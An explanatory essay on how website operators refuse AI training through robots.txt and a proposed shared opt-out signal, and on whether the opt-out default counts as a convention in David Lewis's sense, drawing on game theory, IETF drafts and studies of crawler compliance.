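# Opting out of AI training: is consent to data use a matter of convention?

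## How does a website refuse AI training, and what does saying nothing mean?

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, train them on text, images and code that they copy in bulk from the public web, and they seldom ask permission first. Most of them let a website's operator refuse by publishing a short machine-readable notice. A company that honours such notices leaves the site's pages out of its training data.

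This is an opt-out rule, under which a developer may train on a work unless someone has refused. Under an opt-in rule, the developer may train on it only if someone entitled to agree has agreed. The two rules differ only for people who have made no choice, perhaps because they never heard there was one to make. What happens to their work is the default, and most of the argument about AI training and consent is about that default.

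### From web page to model

Collecting web pages to train a model begins with a crawler, a program that automatically requests pages, stores copies and follows their links to further pages. A model's developer may run its own crawler, or it may get pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit that gives away copies of a large part of the web, or from firms that scrape sites and sell the results. The developer then filters out menus, advertisements, duplicates and spam, and splits the remaining text into short pieces, each a word or part of a word.

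The next step is to train a language model, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training software runs a stretch of text through the function, compares the function's prediction of the next piece with the actual next piece, and adjusts the parameters to make the right answer slightly more likely. It repeats this over the whole collection.

After training, the model doesn't contain the page as a file that somebody could find and delete. The page's contribution is spread over parameters that every other page also changed. Models do sometimes reproduce passages word for word, but even those passages aren't stored in any particular place. A developer who wants to respect a late refusal can erase the stored copy and leave the page out of the next model. The only certain way to remove it from the current model is to retrain from scratch without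 it. Researchers have methods for removing the influence of selected material that take less computation, but these don't guarantee that the result matches a model never trained on the page.

A refusal affects only future training. If a novelist discovers today that a two-year-old model was trained on her blog, she can add a line to her site to keep her next post out of the next model, but this won't change the old one.

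### The robots.txt file

The usual place for a refusal is robots.txt, a plain text file at the top level of a website. Site operators have used such files to steer crawlers since 1994, and in September 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes the internet's technical standards, published the format as a standard called RFC 9309. A Japanese guide for site owners, AI観測ラボ's *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026), has a short example for someone who wants to stay out of OpenAI's training data and still turn up in ChatGPT's search results:

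```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
```

The "User-agent" line names the crawler that the lines below it apply to. GPTBot is the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training material. The "Disallow" line gives the start of the addresses that this crawler should not visit. Every address on a site begins with a slash, so a slash alone covers the whole site. The second group allows OAI-SearchBot, which serves ChatGPT's search, to visit the entire site. A group with an asterisk in place of a name applies to every crawler that has no group of its own. If two rules match the same address, the longer one applies, so an operator can disallow a whole site except for one folder.

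None of this stops a crawler. RFC 9309 states that its rules are "not a form of access authorization". Crawlers are asked to honour them, but a program that skips the file gets the page just as a reader's browser would. An operator who wants to keep crawlers out needs other tools, such as a login or a network filter that blocks known crawlers.

The robots.txt standard also covers only crawling, not how anyone uses the content afterwards, a point Google made in an October 2026 video summarised in *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026). An operator can use it to tell a crawler not to fetch a page, but not to allow fetching for a search index while refusing AI training.

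Developers addressed the gap by introducing more names, as OpenAI did with its two crawlers. *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026) describes Google-Extended as a name created for use in robots.txt files. Google still collects pages for its search engine, and a website can use a rule addressed to Google-Extended to tell the company whether it may train its Gemini models on those pages. The same rule covers grounding, which means fetching web pages when a user asks a question so that a chatbot can answer from them.

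An operator who wants to refuse everybody therefore has to list GPTBot, ClaudeBot, Google-Extended and every other crawler by name, and keep the list up to date. Kessler (2026), in *One robots.txt line, four AI companies*, notes that any site which stopped updating its list left gaps that sellers of web data could point to. When a new company launches a crawler under a new name, the crawler is missing from nearly every site's list, even on sites that have refused all the company's competitors.

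### One signal for four companies

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each announced that they would honour a single shared instruction, and an Anthropic engineer, Kevin Kelley, told an IETF mailing list the same day that his company had started building support for it. Kelley had written the specification. The idea, set out by Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, is to keep the format of robots.txt exactly as it is and to put a purpose where the crawler's name would go. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces the draft's own illustration:

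```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

An operator uses these three lines to state a preference for AI training on the press kit and against it on the rest of the site. Software that does not recognise the new name skips the group, as it would for any unfamiliar crawler. Kessler explains that the double underscore is there because some programs match names loosely and might otherwise treat the group as applying to them.

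Kelley borrowed the meaning of "AI training" from a longer-running IETF effort, the AI Preferences (AIPREF) working group. The group's current draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), defines it as using a file or other digital asset "to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model". This excludes training models that only classify, rank or score. It also excludes grounding, where a model uses a page to answer a question, because that doesn't change the model's parameters.

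The companies did not agree on a starting date. Microsoft will read the signal as it crawls, starting on 1 February 2027. Google gives 2027 in its blog post and early 2027 in its technical documentation. OpenAI wrote "in the coming months", and Kelley named no date for Anthropic. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that Meta has made no commitment, though a spokesman said the company strongly supports publishers' ability to express preferences.

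The shared line also won't have quite the same effect everywhere. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes a statement by Google's John Mueller that the company plans to treat the line as a refusal addressed to Google-Extended, unless the operator has written a separate rule for that name. Because Google-Extended also governs grounding, Gemini may stop citing the pages of an operator who meant to refuse only training.

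The proposal is still far from being a standard. The IETF's page for the draft carries a notice that the organisation does not endorse it and that it has "no formal standing". Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, writes that anyone can submit an individual draft like this one, and that people submit more than a thousand a year. Alissa Cooper heads the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, and has taken part in the discussions of the working group, AIPREF. The group had already adopted two other drafts, one for the vocabulary and one for attaching preferences to content. The second, IETF's *AI Preference Attachment* (2025), contains a mechanism much like Kelley's. It adds a new kind of line, "Content-Usage", to the ordinary groups of robots.txt. Kelley's version has the advantage that many existing crawlers could read it sooner.

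Cooper nevertheless thinks the formal status may not matter. If the largest search and AI companies all read the same signal, and operators change their files to match, that signal becomes the standard in practice, whatever the IETF later decides. Alex Springer, technical lead of the publishers' coalition SPUR, objects to this. He told the trade press that backing a draft together before the IETF had reviewed it was "the antithesis" of the standards process.

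Cooper also objects to the content of Kelley's proposal, which has no search preference and leaves aside grounding, where she sees the industry's attention moving. The working group had also provisionally agreed, for the most part, on a definition of search, and the two companies that together hold almost the whole search market had signed up to the proposal. It could have let operators write "search yes, training no" in one place.

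Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that represents online publishers, called the signal "window dressing" because the companies have not promised to stop buying from third-party scrapers or using sources such as Common Crawl. His objection matters because training data can reach a company through these third parties as well as through its own crawler.

A notice on a site reaches the crawlers that visit it, but does not accompany copies of the site that someone else made earlier.

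### What silence means

Keller and Thomson's draft gives software three possible answers to whether a use is acceptable: allowed, disallowed and unknown. If neither the website's operator nor anyone else has stated a preference about training, the answer is unknown. Software that needs a firmer answer may fall back on a default, but the draft "takes no position" on what that default should be. The draft is unfinished and carries a warning that its text does not reflect the group's consensus.

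Their rules for conflicting statements are equally cautious. If any statement disallows a use, the use counts as disallowed, even if another statement allows it. If none disallows it and at least one allows it, it counts as allowed. If no statement does either, its status stays unknown, so silence never counts as permission.

Kelley's draft similarly treats an operator as having expressed no preference if no group in the file names the new signal. Kessler reports that this means a general ban on crawlers does not count as a refusal of training, because the draft forbids software to read a group addressed to the asterisk as if it named the signal. Kessler also reports that older refusals addressed to one company do not carry over to other companies.

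| What the operator has written | Request about fetching | Preference about training under Kelley's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | None |
| `User-agent: *` and `Disallow: /` | Every crawler without a group of its own should stay away | None |
| `User-agent: GPTBot` and `Disallow: /` | OpenAI's training crawler should stay away | None |
| `User-agent: __usage_ai-training` and `Disallow: /` | None | Against |
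| `User-agent: __usage_ai-training` and `Allow: /` | None | In favour |

The second row matters less for a crawler that obeys robots.txt, since it won't fetch the pages anyway. It matters when a company gets the pages another way. For example, an operator might ban all crawlers except one company's search crawler. That company would then hold a seemingly lawful copy of the whole site, and under the draft the operator would have stated no view on whether the company may train on it. By Kelley's own account, as Kessler relays it, every robots.txt file published before the proposal also leaves this preference unstated.

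There is a fair case for reading old bans narrowly. Someone who blocked all crawlers in 2010 was probably thinking about server load or privacy, not generative AI. But someone who left a site open in 2010 had no opinion about generative AI either. The draft treats both operators as having expressed no preference. The difference arises later, when a developer must either train on pages marked "unknown" or leave them out.

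Another of Springer's objections, as Abu-Fadel reports it, is that the draft treats training as permitted unless a publisher explicitly opts out. The wording Kessler describes doesn't go that far, because it treats silence as "no preference" rather than as permission. But Springer seems to me right that pages with no stated preference will be used for training, or at least nobody has promised otherwise.

 

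The four companies promised to respect a refusal, but they did not promise to leave out the pages of operators who have said nothing. The opt-out rule therefore comes from the companies' practice, not from the technical documents.

Even the meaning of a partial refusal is unsettled. Under an ordinary robots.txt file, a crawler may visit any address that no rule mentions. If the same principle applied to training preferences, an operator who refused training for one folder might appear to favour it for the rest of the site. On 5 November 2026 JF Farny opened a thread on the IETF mailing list to clarify the difference between no preference, a default of "allowed" and a preference in favour. The next day he opened another about who is bound by a reading of robots.txt, and for how long.

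Microsoft's plans show how a website's refusal can stop counting. Since 2023 the company has let operators limit its AI uses of their pages with two tags, NoArchive and NoCache. After 1 March 2027, Kessler reports, it will stop reading either tag as a statement about training or grounding. Operators who relied on them can record a temporary preference in Microsoft's webmaster tools from 15 December 2026, or adopt the new controls. Those who miss the news will be treated as if they had never refused. Under an opt-in rule, the same change of format would leave Microsoft without permission to use the pages.

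### Honouring a refusal without needing permission

OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the company's support for the signal as a "voluntary effort". It adds that OpenAI's existing crawler controls will stay in force and that the company will keep adapting its practices as the discussions evolve. However, companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to respecting machine-readable preferences, as Cooper points out, although signing the code is itself voluntary.

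On the same day OpenAI published a second post, "Fair use benefits everyone". Fair use is the US legal doctrine that permits some copying without the copyright owner's permission. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) describes the post as a selection of excerpts from 20 court filings that support the view that AI training is fair use. Those who filed them include authors, librarians, law professors, trade groups and the United States government. OpenAI accused The New York Times, which sued it in December 2023, of seeking "an undeserved payday". The post mentioned none of the filings on the newspaper's side.

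The case is now before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, together with similar suits. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from works without reproducing them, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. The publishers argue that the companies copied without a licence and built products that compete with the originals. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial.

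OpenAI's two posts are consistent. OpenAI will honour refusals, but it denies that the law requires it to have permission. Similarly, a photographer may believe that she has every right to take pictures in a public street and still delete one when a passer-by objects. She does so without conceding that she needed his permission, and if she stops deleting such pictures next year, she will not think that she has broken any duty.

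One defence of the opt-out rule is that people who could have refused and did not have thereby agreed. Another is that nobody's agreement was necessary, so it hardly matters what their silence meant. A crawler behaves the same way under either defence. But evidence that most site operators have never heard of the opt-out signal would badly damage the first defence and leave the second untouched. A ruling that training requires a licence would defeat the second but not the first, and a developer would then have to show that silence amounts to a licence.

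Some parts of the arrangement are a matter of agreement. The signal can begin with one underscore or two, and operators can put it in robots.txt or somewhere else, as long as everyone uses the same spelling and place. Driving on the left or the right is a similar choice, since either side works if all drivers use it. The treatment of people who have said nothing looks different, because developers gain from one default and creators may gain from the other.

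## Is the crawling custom a convention whose terms agreement makes right?

If the opt-out rule is a convention like driving on the right, it needs no justification beyond being the established practice. Developers copy a site unless it refuses, and a novelist who complains that nobody asked her would be making the same mistake as a British driver who insists on driving on the left in France.

Whether crawling works this way depends on what gives a custom like driving on the right its authority. Most later writers start from the philosopher David Lewis's account in his book *Convention* (1969).

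### Lewis's five conditions

Lewis began with coordination problems, in which people gain by making matching choices and have more than one way to match. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road face one. So do two friends who want to eat together and like two restaurants equally well. A convention, for Lewis, is a regularity in behaviour that solves a coordination problem which keeps coming up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) quotes his five conditions, which look like this for French driving:

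1. Everyone conforms. French drivers keep right.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform. A driver entering a blind bend counts on the oncoming car being on its own side.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of behaviour. All drivers rank "everyone right" and "everyone left" far above any mixture.
4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided at least all but one do. If the rest keep right, each driver wants the last one to keep right too, whether that is himself or a stranger.
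5. Some other regularity, incompatible with this one, would have served. If all but one kept left, everyone would want the last driver to keep left.

All this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis relaxed "everyone" to "almost everyone" in his final version, which the philosophers Southwood and Eriksson quote in *Norms and Conventions* (2011), so a convention of driving on one side of the road still exists when one drunk driver uses the wrong lane.

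Such a practice continues without police because each driver wants to match the others. It doesn't require promises either. David Hume, whose account Lewis developed, gave the example of two men who row a boat in time with each other without any explicit agreement.

Lewis argued that conventions tend to become norms. When driving, for example, other people expect and want me to keep right, and I want to as well, given that they do. Other things being equal, a person ought to do what suits both his own preferences and everyone else's. Southwood and Eriksson reject the step from convention to norm. They hold that a convention is a pattern in what people do and want, while a norm is a principle that a group accepts and criticises its members for breaking, so a group can have either without the other.

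For crawling, which of them is right matters less than the fact that Lewis's argument relies on the preferences of everyone involved. If one side would prefer a different practice, the argument gives that side much less reason to think the existing one is right.

### Breaking a custom and wronging someone

Small children treat some rules as mere customs. From the 1970s, the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his collaborators asked children whether misdeeds such as hitting another child or wearing pyjamas to school were wrong, and whether they would still be wrong if the teacher allowed them or at a school in another country. By their fourth birthday, most children thought hitting was wrong whatever the teacher said, because it hurt somebody, but that wearing pyjamas was wrong only where there was a rule against it. Turiel classed judgements about hitting as moral and those about pyjamas as conventional.

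His questions apply easily to crawling. If every AI company copied novels without asking, and the authorities approved, someone who still called the copying wrong would be making a moral complaint. An objection only that a company ignored robots.txt when its competitors respect it may be a conventional one.

Psychologists dispute how far Turiel's results extend across cultures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* reviews the dispute and treats the question as open. Richard Shweder and colleagues found that Indian participants considered it a moral offence for an eldest son to have a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death, while Americans saw nothing wrong with it. Turiel replied that the Indian participants believed the act did harm because it would deny the father's soul salvation. Jonathan Haidt then tried stories in which nobody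 seemed to get hurt, such as a family eating its dog after a car had killed it. Participants in the Brazilian city of Recife were more likely than those in Philadelphia to condemn these acts in moral terms, and social class made a bigger difference than city. But Haidt asked about punishment, which Turiel's school does not accept as a test, and did not ask whether an authority could make the act all right. Two later studies by Berniūnas and colleagues kept close to Turiel's questions, and participants again gave moral verdicts on many acts they themselves called harmless.

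Even if Turiel were right about every culture, his test would have another limit, because it sorts judgements into kinds without checking whether they are true. If every novelist said that unlicensed training is wrong whatever the custom, this would show that novelists have a moral objection, but they could still be mistaken.

Nicholas Southwood, in *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, locates the difference between moral and conventional judgements in what they rest on. W.A. Edmundson sets out the argument in a 2012 review for Jotwell. An Oxford don who says that one must pass the port to the left eventually has to appeal to what people do at Oxford, whereas someone who says that rape is wrong doesn't have to appeal to what people do anywhere. Edmundson raises the difficulty that the don might justify his rule by some general value without mentioning the custom. Southwood answers that this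 would leave out the fact that the practice is the don's own and that he is attached to it.

Southwood also allows a social practice to play a secondary part in a moral judgement, by creating the conditions in which a moral principle applies. For example, driving on the left in France is morally wrong because it endangers people, and French practice only determines that the left is the dangerous side. Refusals in robots.txt could work the same way. A developer who ignores one overrides an explicitly stated wish, and that may wrong the person who stated it. Custom determines only that those characters in that file express the wish.

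Some philosophers think that following customs matters morally in itself. The Blog of the APA (2025) discusses several, including Sarah Buss, who gives good manners an essential role in moral life. If she is right, a company deserves some credit for honouring robots.txt when no law requires it to. But a custom can be unfair to some of the people who follow it, even if they all follow it with perfect manners.

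### Format, default and permission

The crawling custom combines answers to three questions: where and in what format an operator writes a refusal, which default should apply, and whether a developer needs anyone's permission to train on a published work at all.

Engineers have been careful to separate the format of preference signals from the question of what silence means. Hingle and Knodel (2025) report in *Robots.txt Is Having a Moment* that the IETF's working group on AI preferences agreed in spring 2025 to support both opt-in and opt-out signals and to treat silence as "out of scope". The group's draft leaves the default open. In *Crawlers, adversaries, and exclusions*, Hardie (2024) called content without any stated preference one of the hardest problems and thought it was probably one for legislators or courts. Hardie headed NASA's webmasters' group in the mid-1990s, when site operators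 and search engines were still working out their customs. His own opinion is that there is no permission unless someone has given it.

A small game shows why the format is easy to settle. Suppose a site can put its refusal either in robots.txt or in the headers its server sends with each page, and a crawler whose operator wants to respect refusals can look in either place. In each cell, the first number is the site's gain and the second is the operator's.

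| | Crawler checks robots.txt | Crawler checks page headers |
|---|---|---|
| **Site writes in robots.txt** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Site writes in page headers** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If a site posts its refusal where the crawler looks, the site gets its wish and the developer avoids a quarrel. Otherwise, the crawler misses the refusal and both lose. Sites and crawlers each do best to use robots.txt once most of the other group does. Agreement on one place therefore makes it the right one, and nobody has a grievance, because agreement on another place would have served everyone equally well.

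(Real formats are a little less innocent. The spelling of a signal favours nobody, but a vocabulary that lacks a word for some use makes it harder to refuse that use.)

Choosing the default is a different game. Suppose creators can either publish openly and opt out if they object, or withhold their work from any developer that hasn't asked. Developers can either copy work unless its creator has refused, or ask first. In this example, with invented numbers, an opt-out rule gives creators a payoff of 1 and developers 3, while an opt-in rule gives creators 3 and developers 1.

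| | Developers copy unless refused | Developers ask first |
|---|---|---|
| **Creators publish and refuse where they mind** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Creators withhold work unless asked** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

The zeros are the payoffs when the two sides' choices don't match. If creators insist on being asked while developers copy anyway, both spend their gains on blocking tools and lawyers. If developers ask permission while creators have only prepared to refuse, nobody answers and nothing gets licensed.

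The top left cell represents an opt-out rule. A creator who alone switches to withholding goes from 1 to 0, and a developer who alone starts asking goes from 3 to 0, so neither switches and the arrangement is stable. The opt-in rule in the bottom right cell is also stable, because a creator who alone switches goes from 3 to 0 and a developer who does so goes from 1 to 0. Both rules therefore pass the test equally well.

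If the developers' payoff under the opt-out rule rose from 3 to 3,000 and the creators' fell from 1 to a hundredth, the top left cell would be exactly as stable as before, since a creator would still prefer a hundredth to nothing. Stability depends only on whether each side would lose by changing its choice alone. It doesn't depend on how the two sides divide the gains, which is what a complaint of unfairness is about.

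Game theorists call this structure the Battle of the Sexes. The encyclopedia's version uses payoffs of 2 and 1, and its entry on convention says that "neither equilibrium is fair". In one even-handed result, each side chooses at random but favours the option it prefers. With the payoffs in the table, creators would withhold three times in four and developers would copy three times in four. They would then fail to match ten times in sixteen, and each side would average only 0.75, less than it gets under the rule it likes least. Following a shared coin toss would give each side an average of 2, and an opt-out rule would also give each side 2 if developers handed creators one unit of their 3. Choosing a default therefore doesn't settle how to divide the proceeds, although people often argue as if it did.

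Because there are two stable outcomes, which one results depends a lot on who moves first. Pierce (2024), in *The text file that runs the internet*, points out that OpenAI explained how to block its crawler only after it had trained the models that made it powerful. By then, a site operator's best option was to use robots.txt. An operator who refused crawling this way was responding to the developers' choice, so the refusal isn't evidence that the operator would have chosen an opt-out rule.

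A defender may reply that Lewis's definition is too strict. Southwood and Eriksson note that some of his critics allow conventions where people prefer different outcomes, including in unequal games like the Battle of the Sexes. The opt-out rule may qualify as a convention on this wider definition. But a convention can then heavily favour one side, so calling the rule a convention no longer helps to justify it.

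Permission doesn't fit into either table, because if a creator has a claim that developers must respect, she still has it when developers commonly ignore it. Hume thought that property itself grew out of convention. On that view, the creator's claim would also rest on custom, but it would still be a right.

### What the crawler writers agreed in 1994

The early history of robots.txt fits Lewis's account surprisingly well. Crawlers in 1993 and 1994 were mostly small projects that built directories or research databases, and many people ran websites from their own computers over slow, expensive lines. A few careless crawlers could crash such a site and run up the phone bill. Martijn Koster, a software engineer, raised the problem on a mailing list for web developers early in 1994. In a message that Pierce quotes, he wrote that robots caused trouble but "at the same time they do provide useful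 services". He wanted a way to limit the damage, not a debate about whether robots were good or bad.

Koster and other administrators and developers worked out the syntax on a separate mailing list, and by June he reported that nearly everyone there had agreed to support it. They could list every robot in existence, and Koster helped maintain that list. Crawler writers promised to respect the file, and site operators learned where to put it. They all had much the same interest in crawlers that worked and sites that stayed up, and each wanted the next crawler to conform as well. There was also an arbitrary alternative, as Lewis required, since the group had first called the file RobotsNotWanted.txt.

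Their agreement was about traffic. In a 2025 message to an IETF list, Brewster Kahle, who founded the Internet Archive and was involved at the time, gave examples of the original worries, such as robots accidentally changing mailing lists or moving the cameras on websites that watched a coffee pot. Pages without a rule stayed open to robots, which made sense when most robots were harmless and an unwanted visit only slowed a site for an afternoon.

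A second understanding developed around the file as search engines became important. A search engine copied a site's pages into its index and sent readers to the site in return. Tony Stubblebine, chief executive of the publishing platform Medium, described the exchange to Pierce as "win-win". Hardie gives this as a reason why a voluntary system lasted so long, because sites wanted the traffic and each side had a stake in the other's success. It also helped that sites could retaliate by blocking a crawler's network addresses or feeding it garbage.

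Sites and search engines were not always on friendly terms. Early search engines relied on labels that sites attached to their own pages, but gave up on them because sites used labels unrelated to the content. Still, both sides gained from search overall. Even site owners who had never heard of robots.txt gained readers when their pages were crawled, so a default that allowed crawling was easy to accept.

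### From search to training

In 2023 Stubblebine announced that Medium would block AI crawlers because its writers were getting "literally zero" in return. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, publishes the ratio of pages a company's crawlers request to visitors the company sends to a site. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) collects these ratios, which are about five to one for conventional search and were roughly 70,900 to one for Anthropic in one week of June 2025. By July 2026 OpenAI's ratio was in the high hundreds, and Anthropic's had dropped below 2,000 as the company divided its traffic among crawlers with separate purposes.

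These figures exaggerate the difference somewhat, because visits that start in a phone app often have no record of their source. Cloudflare also sells tools for blocking and charging crawlers. But training would still do badly on this measure after any correction, because copying a page for training, by design, sends no visitors to the site.

Search may be moving the same way. The Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. According to Chowdhury's summary of the study, they clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits where Google showed an AI summary and 15% of visits where it didn't. Pew does not claim that the summaries caused the difference.

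The opt-out default for training does not clearly meet all of Lewis's conditions. Most large developers conform to it, in that they train on pages whose operators have said nothing. But people who put up websites before anyone trained a chatbot can't have expected this use, so the default could not have been common knowledge. Developers and site operators also have different preferences, as assumed in the second table.

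The comparison with driving fails most clearly in whether others want the last holdout to conform. When everyone else keeps right, a driver who keeps left endangers them, and they all want him to stop. But a developer that asks permission while all others copy without asking endangers no one. Creators would welcome it, and any complaint would come from the company's shareholders.

The table therefore favours the convention view by giving creators nothing when a developer asks and they had prepared only to refuse. Many would simply answer the email. The table also favours that view by treating the opt-in rule as stable, which assumes that creators can withhold their work. With nothing stronger than robots.txt to protect them, they can't. If all its competitors asked and paid, a developer that quietly went on copying would get the same material for less. An opt-in rule would need blocking tools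 or law to hold it in place, so it isn't the sort of alternative Lewis had in mind.

Honouring refusals comes closer to being a real convention. Site operators want each additional developer to do it. A developer that already honours refusals has reason to want its rivals to do the same, so that they don't train on material it has left out.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, provides another way to ask whether the search understanding carries over. In this theory, norms about information belong to the setting in which people share it. They cover who may pass on what kind of information, about whom, to whom and on what terms. For example, a doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's illness, but he breaks the norms of the setting if he tells her employer, even though the facts are the same and she had already disclosed them to him.

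On this view, the fact that anyone can open a web page doesn't settle what anyone may do with it. A person who described her divorce on a support forum in 2012 shared it with other members, and perhaps with strangers who found the thread through a search engine and could read it in context. Training brings in a new recipient with a new purpose, and the material may come out in a conversation unconnected with the forum. Hardie describes how Google trained AI models on data from its search engine, so sites that had opted into search were also opted into training without making a new decision.

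Contextual integrity has limits here. Nissenbaum designed it for personal information, and a plumbing manual contains none. The manual's publisher wants payment rather than control over who knows what. The theory also lets a new practice override established norms if it serves the purposes of the setting better. A developer could argue that people post plumbing advice to help strangers fix their pipes, and that a chatbot helps more strangers. That might well be true of the plumber, but it is harder to argue for the forum. In both cases the developer has to make the argument and can't just rely on the custom that grew up around search.

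### Whether crawlers obey

A convention requires people to conform, so it matters whether crawlers follow robots.txt. The most careful experiment is *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025). The team, at Duke University, tested four robots.txt files in turn on a busy site that the university controls, each for two weeks. The first file disallowed three minor addresses. The second set a 30-second wait between requests, the third limited crawlers to a single folder, and the fourth disallowed the whole site. The last two exempted eight crawlers, most of them for search engines.

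The researchers gave each crawler a score between 0 and 1 for each rule. Under the total ban, the score is the share of a crawler's requests that went to robots.txt, so a crawler with a score of 1 requested nothing else.

| Crawler | Operator | Wait 30 seconds | One folder only | Total ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 0.63 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
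| Bytespider | ByteDance | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | 0.91 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Applebot | Apple | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Average over all categories | | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that crawlers obey strict rules less than lenient ones, and their averages support this. But crawlers could easily score well on waiting. A crawler that made only one request counted as obeying, and many already left 30 seconds between requests before being asked to. The pattern also reverses for crawlers that collect AI training data, which as a group scored 0.77 on the total ban, 0.56 on waiting and 0.35 on the single folder. OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers took nothing from a site that was completely closed to them. ByteDance, which had not promised to respect robots.txt, ran a crawler that ignored it almost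 entirely.

Kim and colleagues describe an earlier and much smaller test with similar results. Of seven AI crawlers that visited a site, the six whose operators had promised to respect robots.txt did so, and Bytespider, whose operator had made no such promise, did not. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites evidence that crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed the rules as written, but notes that the scope of a rule can be ambiguous.

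Some of the disobedience may not be deliberate. Under the total ban, 15 of the 47 crawlers never fetched the file, and fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers rechecked it within a week. Some of the traffic also came from impostors, so the scores can be unfair to the crawlers they impersonated.

In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, presented in October 2025, Cui, Zha and colleagues report violations that the Duke experiment didn't catch. They chose five websites that had unique live information and had barred AI assistants' crawlers. ChatGPT-User and PerplexityBot obtained the information anyway. On their own server, the researchers confirmed that ChatGPT-User was opening forbidden addresses, although OpenAI had promised in its documentation that it wouldn't. The same crawler complied fully with Duke's total ban, so its behaviour must vary with the time or the kind of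 request. OpenAI uses it for grounding answers, not for training.

Cui and colleagues also tested whether models had memorised text from sites that barred AI crawlers. Commercial models reproduced 382 of 2,622 sentences and open models reproduced 93. A reproduced sentence doesn't prove that a developer broke a promise, because the developer may have copied the page before the ban or got it from somebody else. The team also found 5,880 cases in which a site's rules for an AI company's own crawler conflicted with its rules for the crawler run by Common Crawl, which supplies many of the same companies.

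Newer traffic fits the custom less well. Cloudflare reported in August 2025 that Perplexity was reaching closed sites through crawlers that didn't identify themselves and kept changing networks. Chowdhury cites the dispute as evidence that robots.txt depends on crawlers identifying themselves honestly. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) reports that crawling triggered by users' requests grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. It also mentions a court case over a shopping agent that worked inside its users' accounts. The developer chose not to have the agent identify itself, and in August 2026 a US appeals court threw out a preliminary order that a retailer had won against it.

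Training crawlers from the best-known American developers seem to respect a plain refusal of a whole site, but partial refusals and other kinds of crawler are much less reliable. This is good evidence that the format works among the companies that have adopted it, but it has no bearing on the default.

### The case for leaving the custom alone

Defenders of the custom can point out that it worked for thirty years with hardly any law behind it. Nobody had to negotiate with millions of site operators before building a search engine or an archive, and a student could write a crawler over a weekend. If the early web had required a licence for each copy, probably only the few companies able to pay for lawyers would have indexed it. Hingle and Knodel list what researchers have done with Common Crawl's free copies, including tracking online censorship and phishing. Common Crawl's director, Rich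 Skrenta, warns that removing publishers' material from such archives threatens the open web.

Tighter rules can also harm the wrong people. A study by Longpre and colleagues, which Chowdhury summarises, examined 14,000 web domains used in common training datasets and found that restrictions on AI crawlers rose steeply between April 2023 and April 2024. Because robots.txt cannot distinguish a commercial training crawler from an archive's or a researcher's, a publisher who reacts against AI companies can easily block archives and researchers too.

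In a message to the IETF list, *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law*, Kahle (2025) also warns that adding AI preferences to robots.txt would turn it into a tool for monetising the internet and invite governments to make its contents binding. He was speaking for himself, and the IETF has taken no such position. He recalls that some people in the United States tried for decades to write robots.txt into law, and that he and others fought them off. In 2017 his organisation, the Internet Archive, announced that it would stop following robots.txt, saying that rules written for search engines often didn't suit an archive. A statute might have made that decision illegal and left a good deal of the web's history unarchived.

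Another argument is that publishing on the open web implies agreement to crawling, because people who do so have known for decades that machines read their pages, and anyone who objects can refuse or require a login. US law has given this reasoning some support. In *Field v. Google*, a 2006 case about search, a federal court in Nevada recognised an implied licence to copy. Chang and He (2025), in *The Liabilities of Robots.txt*, read the decision as requiring site operators to say so in robots.txt if they don't want to grant such a licence.

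Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the custom to Pierce as an exchange. OpenAI respects the file and keeps ChatGPT free for most users, which he called "the reciprocal trade that everybody's interested in". Without that trade, he said, the web would start to close.

Kwon may well be right about that, but it makes the defence conditional. If openness depends on a trade that both sides want, then a default that one side regards as a bad trade will reduce openness, and this has begun. In 2025 Cloudflare started blocking AI training crawlers by default on websites newly joining its network (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, *Content Independence Day, one year on*). Since 15 September 2026, it has by default blocked training crawlers and AI agents on new sites' pages that carry advertising, while letting search crawlers through, as announced in *Your site, your rules* (Cloudflare,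 2026). Cloudflare's guidance (2026) tells site operators to expect visitors or "other equitable compensation" from search crawlers, but sets no such expectation for training.

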